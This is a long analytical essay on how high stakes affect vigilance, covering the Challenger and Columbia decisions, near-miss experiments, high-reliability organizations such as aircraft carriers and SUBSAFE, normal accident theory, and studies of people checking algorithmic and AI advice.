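After the tenth flight, Thiokol argued that the shuttle could keep flying despite the erosion of its O-rings. It calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inch still held pressure. NASA treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin. Marshall listed the erosion in its problem-tracking system as "not a constraint to future launches."

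The margin depended on NASA's understanding of what caused the erosion, which was incomplete. In April 1984 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, concluded that a leak test was probably making the erosion worse. Technicians checked the seals by forcing air between the two rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. NASA had raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. According to the commission's table, gas damaged a segment joint on one of the eight flights inspected before the final increase and on six of the next fifteen, though the commission's text puts the later figure at more than half.

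Headquarters asked for a formal review that month. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 but did not give its final answer until August 1985, and the shuttle flew eight times in between.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time in Florida was 26°F. The coldest earlier launch had left the rubber O-rings in the booster joints at about 53°F. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the problem to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge." He feared that the first ring would seal too slowly, and that by then the joint would have opened too far for the second ring to work.

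The Rogers Commission reconstructed two telephone conferences from testimony. After the first, Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and thought the manager of the whole shuttle program should know. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell the program manager.

The second teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people in three places. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on the 22nd flight, which launched on a warm day. Boisjoly answered that the 15th flight, the coldest, had far more soot. When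 others asked him for numbers, he said he had none beyond what he had shown them, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

Thiokol's staff asked for a five-minute break from the call and took thirty minutes. One engineer sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. The managers were reassured by a test in which a ring had still sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation against launching without asking the engineers to vote. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call, so they had no say either.

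Challenger launched the next morning with its booster joints at about 31°F. The seals in one joint of the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. No engineer could have proved it, since five of the six segment joints held even on the fatal flight.

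This amounts to a very high response threshold. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, then under the threshold rule a launch should be delayed whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.1%. Mulloy was worried about more than one lost day, because a 53-degree limit could have disrupted launches all winter. But even if that made the false alarm 20 times as bad, the threshold would be only about 2%, whereas Lund was trying to reach something close to 100%.

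The argument about temperature relied on two flights, one cold and one warm, both with soot, although better evidence was available. Shuttles had returned from 24 flights, and NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of them. The commission's table shows hot gas reaching the rings in a segment joint on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If cold made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 times, though the 65°F cutoff was chosen with hindsight. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure. But among the 15 flights after that increase, gas reached the rings on all four cold flights and only two of the eleven warmer ones, so the higher pressure doesn't account for the difference.

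### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

Diane Vaughan thinks the managers believed the shuttle was safe, and in *System Effects* she gives three reasons for this belief. The first is the evidence that reached the people who worked on the boosters. Some of it was mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one. Some seemed weak, like the soot of January 1985, which people blamed on freak weather. Some became routine, like the hot gas that reached a seal in a nozzle joint on nine of the ten flights from January 1985 until the accident. Each safe landing made this look more normal. As a result, the group came to accept more damage without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk.

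Vaughan's second reason is production pressure. NASA depended on Congress for money every year and earned it by keeping to a schedule. It could delay the schedule for an obvious threat but not for a long study of an ambiguous one. The third reason is what she calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organization is divided keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides it. Senior officials reviewed every flight, but they relied on analysis from the engineers and managers who had already accepted the damage. On this account, people mostly followed the rules, and doing so made everyone more confident.

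The opposing view is that managers knew what they were risking. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission held that the managers responsible for the joints, at both Marshall and Thiokol, "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He wrote that management exaggerated reliability "to the point of fantasy," either for its own consumption or for the public's. This leaves the main disagreement open, because managers who believed the exaggerated estimates were not knowingly gambling.

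Vaughan's best evidence is how NASA handled other faults. For example, it stopped flying to repair a cracked fuel duct in the main engine because everyone agreed that the crack could destroy the shuttle. Managers willing to risk a crew to protect the schedule would probably have flown with the crack too. Several managers testified that they expected the second ring to work unless every measurement in the joint was at its worst. They had an obvious motive to say so after the accident, but Thiokol had told Marshall much the same in early 1984. Even Boisjoly had been willing to fly in warmer weather, because tests showed that the second ring could seal in the first fraction of a second.

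Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is weaker. The erosion on the second flight never entered Marshall's tracking system, though other faults from that period did. NASA processed the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally handled such changes, although members of that board signed it. A launch constraint is supposed to hold up flights until someone resolves the problem, but the Rogers Commission found that the two most senior shuttle managers didn't know about the constraint or Mulloy's six waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings, but the paperwork for Challenger's last flight never mentioned them. None of this proves concealment, since a manager who thinks a problem is minor will also leave it out of a briefing. But Vaughan goes too far when she says that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. Headquarters had heard about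 the erosion in 1984 and received a briefing on the seals in August 1985, but that history also included the constraint and the waivers, which the two managers didn't know about.

The evidence favors Vaughan on what the managers believed and the commission on how they handled information. The claim that they "should have known" is also compatible with most of her account. Her account is the more troubling one for the argument that high stakes make people careful. Someone who knowingly gambles might respond to a harsher penalty, but a manager who thinks the seals are fine will see no reason to stop, however terrible a failure would be.

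### Foam strikes before Columbia

The shuttle's large fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. The designers intended none of it to come loose, but pieces broke off during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) estimates that foam from one spot, a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle's nose, came off on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. Foam often damaged the heat-resistant tiles, but NASA already budgeted for replacing tiles after every flight, so it came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA also had a reassuring label, "in-family," for faults like those it had seen before.

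In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the ramp hit a metal ring on one of the boosters. Managers gave this a lower priority than earlier foam losses from the same place, reasoning that nothing serious had happened. They set the deadline for a fix after the next launch, then postponed it until after the following one, which was Columbia's.

About 82 seconds into Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, a piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day and began analyzing it without waiting for orders. They could not see how badly the wing was damaged, so they asked for pictures from the Defense Department. Managers cancelled a request that had not gone through the proper channels, and told engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images but did not explain how. Like Lund, the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, which they could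 hardly do without the pictures they were asking for.

Without pictures of the damage, engineers relied on a computer model called Crater, which they applied to an impact 400 times outside its validated range. Their report called the analysis incomplete and uncertain, but a manager left out those doubts when summarizing it aloud for the team running the mission. Linda Ham, who chaired that team, kept repeating that foam was not a safety issue. Safety officers attended the meetings this time, but they listened and agreed. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up.

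The engineers noticed the warning both times. NASA then misjudged it, and those who doubted the judgment had no authority to act. But the board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one that Ray and Boisjoly's colleagues had written about the O-rings. And in 2003 the crew was already in orbit, so managers could no longer postpone the launch.

The Columbia board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows that death may be imminent and NASA's managers did not think so. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this argument, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's endorsement of her theory isn't independent. The facts about the foam still help test the theory. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, brought astronauts into management and set up a new safety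 office. But each center's safety staff still answered to that center's director, and the projects they checked still funded them. If a few reckless managers had caused the first accident, replacing them should have helped more than it did.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

NASA's reaction to the foam strike of October 2002 suggests that a near miss may reassure people. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* by having students, NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one saved from failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one.

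In a second experiment, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover that might damage its wheels. The student participants' pay depended on how well they did. Everyone received the same information, including data on earlier failures and estimates of the damage, except that one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that the group that read about near misses made riskier choices. They argue that a near miss lowers the risk people feel, even when the calculated risk stays the same.

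Expertise gives only limited protection against the sense of security that a near miss can produce. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes in which both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

Some near misses make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. When people saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss), they underestimated the danger and took more risks. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss), they took more precautions. You might conclude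 that your town is safe if a storm misses it, but you are more likely to leave next time if a storm drops a tree where your car was parked an hour earlier.

The same event can often be either type of near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an association of workplace-health specialists, stresses that the two types are ways of seeing a near miss, and that most people see near misses as false alarms until a disaster happens. The soot of January 1985 could mean that the backup ring had worked, or that hot gas had got past the first ring and only a doubtful second one remained. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* suggests that personality matters too. Its ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, measures a general tendency to see near misses one way or the other, and people's scores predicted how they responded to a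 disaster scenario.

In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who read about an earlier hurricane threat that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past. They also felt more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices, but their appetite for risk was unchanged. Dillon adds in *Close encounters* that a near miss seems to change how bad people think the event would be more than how likely they think it is. If so, a catastrophe may seem less severe after each escape, even though the actual stakes haven't changed.

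### What a near miss should teach

Safe returns are some evidence of safety, so it wasn't foolish of NASA's engineers to learn from them. The mistake was to learn only half the lesson. The risk on each flight is the chance that the fault appears, multiplied by the chance that it then destroys the shuttle:

risk = P(fault) × P(loss, given the fault).

Suppose that engineers expect a seal to burn on 1 flight in 100 and think that a burned seal has a 50% chance of destroying the shuttle. The risk is then 0.5% per flight. Seals then burn on three of the next ten flights, and the shuttle survives all three. The survivals are a reason to lower the estimated chance that a burned seal destroys the shuttle, from 50% to 20% for someone who began by thinking every value equally likely. But the estimated chance of a burn should rise to something like 30%, which makes the risk about 6% per flight, 12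 times the original estimate. An engineer who counted only the survivals would multiply 1% by 20% and conclude that the risk had fallen to 0.2%.

Whether a near miss is good news depends on what people expected. NASA had expected no erosion in the shuttle's O-rings, so the first eroded O-ring was bad news about the design, even though it held. By the 15th flight, people expected some erosion, and the same kind of damage no longer surprised them.

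If the experiments apply to dangerous technology in general, people will give less weight to a warning each time a similar one passes without harm, even if they know the official odds. They will respond best to near misses that leave visible damage. A report that "the system recovered" will therefore tend to reassure readers, while a report on the same event that lists which safeguards failed and how many remained should alarm them more. Some critics already accuse AI companies of gradually discounting warnings in this way, though some organizations, such as aircraft carriers, seem to resist doing so.

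*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines US carriers. Airlines changed their procedures after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but learned from near misses only when the signs of a major risk were obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen told the newspaper that airlines give more attention to near misses than any other industry does, so less careful industries may miss even more. The study's findings are consistent with the experiments, though airlines may have been right to ignore some of the milder events.

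Other field evidence fits less well. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for signs that the unnecessary evacuation had made people ignore the second warning. They found that the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions.

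Scenario experiments also simplify the problem that NASA faced. Everyone in the rover experiment had the same damage estimates, so the riskier choices are easy to call a bias. NASA's engineers had no agreed estimate and had to work out the odds partly from the flights themselves. The participants also read about somebody else's luck and decided within a single session. They had not approved earlier flights, and their careers did not depend on the next one. Past approvals and career pressure can make the bias worse in an organization, but the organization can also correct it by paying for tests or giving a skeptical engineer the power to stop a launch.

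The most important limitation of the experiments is that they test people individually. On the night before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly saw the soot from the 15th flight as a near disaster, while Mulloy still thought the joint had enough margin to fly. At Thiokol, the alarmed engineers worked for managers who did not share their alarm. Dillon says researchers have yet to establish which view prevails when people with different experiences of near misses decide together.

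## Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the case that dangerous work can stay careful

On American aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranked sailor must halt flight operations at once, without asking a superior, if something looks seriously wrong. According to *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), officers may later criticize the sailor's judgment, but they don't penalize a mistaken halt and often publicly congratulate a sailor for a correct one. Boisjoly could argue against launching Challenger, but he had no power to stop it.

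Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts were part of a Berkeley research group that studied carriers, US air traffic control and a California electricity company. They called these high-reliability organizations because they do dangerous work for years with far fewer serious accidents than their hazards would suggest. The group spent time with people on ordinary working days, whereas research on disasters usually starts from an accident. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier credits such methods with giving the study of high-risk organizations new vitality. The group's findings are the best evidence that people can stay careful for years when the stakes are high.

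### A dozen people listening for a wrong setting

To land on a carrier, a jet catches a steel cable with a hook under its tail. Machinery below the deck lets the cable run out against a resistance that must be set for the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook off, and one that is too light can let the jet roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Four teams in different compartments each set one machine by hand, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be following the settings over the communications network. Experienced listeners barely listen to the words, but they react almost instantly when something breaks the routine.

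Working on a flight deck is very different from watching a radar screen alone. Crew members have something to respond to every few minutes, and each person's work depends on someone else having done theirs properly. According to Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts called this "heedful interrelating" when they wrote about flight decks in 1993.

By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Veterans of the job guessed that six or seven serious errors had happened across the whole fleet in 20 years. From this Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million. A ship with exactly that error rate would have about a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without a serious error, so Enterprise may have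 been no better than the rest of the fleet. The fleet's record is impressive, but crews did not document wrong settings that somebody caught in time, because the Navy did not require them to. Nobody could have said whether the listeners were catching ten mistakes a year or a thousand, which is surprising in an organization known for its attention to small failures.

Air traffic controllers rely more on distance, keeping aircraft about five miles apart so that there is usually time to correct a mistake. La Porte and Paula Consolini also described controllers gathering behind a colleague whose screen was filling with aircraft, to help watch the traffic and offer suggestions.

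Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, reduce the research to five practices. People treat small lapses as signs of larger trouble, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the work in progress, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most take charge in a crisis. On a carrier, authority shifts this way every day. Despite the ship's steep hierarchy, officers from different units plan the next day's flying mostly by arguing it out, and a superior gives an order only when they can't agree.

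Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a Finnish summary of the research, describes constant worry about failure as "not an easy state to sustain." Rochlin and colleagues think high crew turnover gives carriers some help with this, though it looks like a weakness. Almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months, so newcomers keep asking why the ship does things a certain way, and longer-serving sailors have to defend it.

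### A lost tool on the flight deck

Researchers on high reliability often cite the case of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. A jet engine can fail if it sucks in a loose tool, so officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony.

The threshold rule shows why this made sense. Suppose diverting the aircraft cost $200,000 in fuel and lost training, and the tool might have destroyed a $60 million jet. Stopping was then worthwhile if the chance of losing the jet was above about 1 in 300. The officers were right to stop even though the tool would probably have done no harm.

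On a ship that punished people for losing tools, the seaman would have done better to keep quiet, since the tool would probably hurt nobody and might never be traced to him. The ceremony removed that incentive for him and for everyone who watched. The missile crews at Malmstrom, by contrast, had learned that they would be punished for admitting mistakes. In a case ashore similar to the seaman's, a Navy squadron recalled an aircraft because a flashlight was missing, and found the flashlight inside.

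Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that junior people on a carrier can call off a landing but can't order one. There is usually little other traffic nearby, so a jet that flies around for another try is almost always safe. At busy airports, some pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Pilots there still need the power to break off a landing, but the runways and procedures must be designed to make using it safe.

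### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed and flooded the engine room. Later that year the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program to make sure submarines keep water out and can surface if they start to flood. It covers design, materials, construction and testing. At each step, staff must collect written evidence that the work meets the requirements. Auditors from inside and outside the responsible organization check that evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine.

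After the Columbia accident, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that his office had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The managers who had to deliver submarines on time and within budget could not relax those requirements on their own, whereas Mulloy had been able to waive the constraint on his own boosters.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Early submarines were much cruder, so SUBSAFE can't account for all of the improvement. But even if better engineering alone had cut the rate to one loss every ten years, the chance of no losses in the 58 years since the Scorpion would be only about 0.3%.

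The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA, whose safety staff had stayed silent, with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident, and had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of Challenger. NASA already knew about these programs, so knowing about a good safety program was evidently not enough to reproduce it. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), dated less than four weeks before Columbia's launch, includes plans for NASA staff to observe a SUBSAFE audit. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), which covers Naval Reactors, came out five months after the accident.

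The NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, also studied the Columbia accident for lessons about itself, but left out Naval Reactors because of its recognized safety record. One lesson was that people should have to prove an operation is safe, rather than prove it is unsafe. SUBSAFE requires proof of safety for every part it covers, which amounts to a low response threshold that nobody has to argue for at the last minute.

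But the program protects only against particular hazards. In 2001 the submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, a sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. The newsletter describes this as a high-reliability culture becoming a low-reliability one within hours.

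### Why Perrow and Sagan expect accidents anyway

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the opposing view, normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that two features of a system make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, such as a line of cars driving nose to tail rather than a hundred yards apart, one event leads to the next so quickly that people have no time to work out what is happening.

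Perrow also thought the two features need incompatible kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time for discussion. If he is right, a better safety culture can't solve the problem, because whatever helps with one feature makes the other harder to handle.

Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* includes the missile alarms, applied this theory to nuclear weapons. One of his examples is a backup that could have helped to start the kind of accidental war it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near Thule in Greenland so that, if the base lost contact, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the warning radar there. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs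 aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been one close enough to destroy the radar, commanders might have taken the blast and the sudden loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

Backups can also hide faults, because a second part can do the work of a broken one until both fail. People may check less carefully if they think someone else will catch their mistakes, or take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan adds that organizations often have reasons not to learn. Someone who reports a close call may be blamed for it, commanders want to protect their units' reputations, and secrecy keeps outsiders from comparing the official account with the evidence.

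The high-reliability researchers have a good reply to Perrow's point about management. Carriers combine strict control with improvisation by switching between them. The chain of command stays in place even when a 20-year-old stops the flying. The arresting gear also shows that backups can work. The four teams set their machines separately, so they can all make the same mistake only if the tower gives them the wrong setting, and other people check the tower.

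Perrow's theory also fits the accident record poorly. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Mining ranks fairly low on his scale of coupling but has long been very dangerous. Perrow himself conceded that he might have judged some systems to be simple or loosely coupled because they had few accidents.

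Leveson and colleagues think both sides misclassify their examples. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft and limited handoffs between sectors. If so, it doesn't show that a good culture can make a tightly coupled system safe. They also think the two sides are thinking of different faults when they argue about backups. A second check helps when one person sets a dial wrong, but not when the design is wrong. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, its software interpreted the vibration as a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Every part had worked as specified, so spare parts would not have prevented the crash.

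The safety record can't settle part of this dispute. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would have about a 94% chance of getting through 60 years safely, and a 63% chance of a disaster within 1,000 years. Perrow could call an accident inevitable, the Berkeley group could admire the 60 safe years, and both would be right. Sagan challenges the Berkeley group more strongly when he shows how an organization can come to believe that its own annual risk is far lower than 1 in 1,000.

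### Studying organizations because they did well

The Berkeley group chose organizations with good safety records and looked for what they had in common, which can mislead. If 100 organizations each have a 10% chance of a serious accident in a decade, however they behave, about 90 will avoid one. Researchers who visit only those 90 may find that people there worry about small failures, but they can't tell whether people in the other ten worried just as much.

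The group also studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, which *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges were not necessarily representative of the whole. The carrier Enterprise, for example, had an excellent record on landings but ran aground on a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that an unusually demanding exercise may have contributed.

Researchers also risk crediting every success to high reliability and explaining every failure as a departure from it. Weick and Sutcliffe count firefighting crews among high-reliability organizations, but the first chapter of their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) is about firefighters who lost control of a fire they had lit on purpose near Los Alamos, New Mexico, in May 2000. At three in the morning, the man in charge asked for 20 fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said he couldn't approve that until his supervisor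 came in at seven, and the crew arrived at eleven. The fire escaped two hours later and eventually destroyed 235 homes. Weick and Sutcliffe's diagnosis that authority stayed with higher-ranking people instead of moving to the person who knew most is plausible, but they made it knowing how the fire ended.

A fairer test is what later happened to the kind of organization the researchers had praised. The carrier Harry S. Truman lost three jets during a deployment in 2024 and 2025, much of it spent fighting in and around the Red Sea. A retired commander told Task & Purpose that a carrier normally loses no jets or one on a deployment (*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025).

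The Truman lost one of its jets because a landing cable failed. Sailors had reassembled the arresting gear incorrectly that morning, and the person who should have inspected it probably didn't look. Investigators blamed fatigue for some of the corner-cutting, and SeaWaves (2025) reports that they also found low staffing and poor training. This kind of failure also happens outside combat. A maintenance error caused an arresting-gear accident that injured eight sailors on the carrier Eisenhower, according to USNI News (2016).

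The cruiser Gettysburg, one of the Truman's escorts, mistook another of the carrier's jets for a missile and shot it down as it returned from an airstrike. Investigators found that people across the group of ships had enough information and time to prevent this, but did not challenge the decision as forcefully as their training required. According to The Maritime Executive, the investigators' report also criticized them for relying too much on technology and too little on judgment.

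A halt can cost more in wartime. If sending jets away would leave the ship exposed, so that a false alarm over a lost tool costs $20 million instead of $200,000, the threshold for halting in the earlier example rises from about 0.3% to 25%. Some of the extra risk in combat is therefore reasonable. But this doesn't excuse the silence on the Gettysburg, because challenging a mistaken order to fire would have taken only a few words. People there spoke up less than they had been trained to, even though the stakes were far higher than on a training cruise.

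One bad deployment can't overturn the earlier findings, especially one that drew attention because it went badly. But Leveson and colleagues had pointed out years before that the carrier research was done in peacetime, when the crew's main goal was to launch and land aircraft safely and officers could cancel flying in bad weather without losing much.

### Conditions that stakes don't supply

The organizations in these studies share several advantages, though not all of them have every one.

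| Condition | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Up to 1,000 arresting-gear settings in a day | The pace of the work |
| Well-understood technology | Air traffic control, which had changed little in 30 years by 2009 | Long experience and slow change |
| Stable budgets | Months of training at sea before a carrier deploys | Decisions by Congress and the Navy |
| Separate safety authority | SUBSAFE's control of technical requirements | A program the Navy built after the Thresher |
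| Cheap halting | No penalty for a mistaken halt | Open sea, spare airfields and a deliberate policy |

High stakes don't automatically create any of these conditions. They can lead people to pay for them, but often only after a disaster. Sailors knew in 1915 that a flooded submarine could kill everyone aboard, but the Navy didn't set up SUBSAFE until 1963.

Some of the conditions are also hard to copy. Air traffic control stayed the same partly because attempts to modernize it failed, which left the skies crowded. A company that competes by changing its product can't easily wait 30 years to understand it. Such a company also has goals besides safety, and employees notice which goals their managers care about. Before the Columbia accident, for example, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

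How easily people can call a halt depends heavily on what they want to halt. A canceled landing wastes some fuel and a few minutes. Declaring a whole ship unready could upset a deployment and damage the captain's career, and Rochlin and colleagues found the Navy very reluctant to do it until a situation was well into the danger zone. They followed one carrier after the Navy had cut two weeks from its training to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, and the researchers could see that the risks to people and equipment were higher. The exercise went ahead, and the referees changed their evaluation procedures to compensate.

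## People who check the decisions of AI systems

Officials who check an algorithm's recommendations have few of a carrier crew's advantages. They often decide alone and may never learn whether a decision was right. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on such oversight and compared their assumptions with research on how well people do it. Most studies suggest that people oversee algorithms badly. They follow wrong recommendations, and they often make the decision worse when they override an algorithm.

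In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, tend to trust algorithms too little. They frequently override their advice to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant faces different stakes from the defendant. The judge may be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have been harmless. This may be one reason judges detain people against the algorithm's advice. If so, high stakes have made them more willing to detain people without helping them tell who is dangerous.

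Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But he warns that a rule requiring human oversight can make a bad algorithm seem safe and shift the blame to the people using it. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when someone frequently overrides it, they should improve it or stop using it.

Doctors are also vulnerable to bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. But no patient's treatment depended on these ratings, so the radiologists might be more careful at work.

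### Raising the stakes of AI advice

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) directly tested whether higher stakes keep people vigilant. In the study, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI adviser that was wrong about 12 of the 40 X-rays. One group read that the disease was mild and had a £1.50 bonus at risk. The other read that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen, had £4.50 at risk and was given a stricter accuracy target.

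With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. People in the low-stakes group who took longer were more likely to stick with a correct judgment when the AI disagreed, but Johnson's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in the high-stakes group.

This study is small. Both groups also gave the task the same median importance rating, five out of five, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that the stakes were much higher. The stricter target could also have changed how people used the AI.

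Larger experiments found some benefit from stakes. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. It therefore paid to decline unless an answer was at least 50% likely to be right. These are the results from one experiment with 843 people:

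| Group | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Putting money at stake made people with access to the AI consult it less often, about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, and answer somewhat more accurately. But they still did worse than people who had neither the AI nor money at stake.

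Another of the experiments, with 812 people, suggests why. Among those with money at stake, people with AI access were about twice as confident as people without it, but correct only half as often. People decide whether to answer based on how likely they think they are to be right, so if bad advice makes them feel sure, a bigger penalty gives them little reason to hold back. The sums were tiny, though, and people who usually get good answers from AI had some reason to trust it in the experiment.

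Shaw and Nave found a larger effect of stakes in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant secretly set to give right or wrong answers. According to Shimabukuro (2026), the share of wrong AI answers that people overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3% when they were paid for accuracy and told after each problem whether they were right, so they still accepted more than half. Because pay and feedback changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from pay, and someone guarding against a rare disaster gets very little feedback.

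### When checking is worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain how a rational person might accept AI advice even when working alone would give better answers. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right alone. Let λ be the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. The person does best to accept the AI's answer when

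P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 95% of the time, and working alone takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. The reviewer should accept the AI's answer unless the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to more than $100. This supports the argument that stakes matter, because the effort counts for relatively less as the reward and penalty grow. But the reviewer must personally receive the reward and bear the penalty, and must know that the AI is less accurate.

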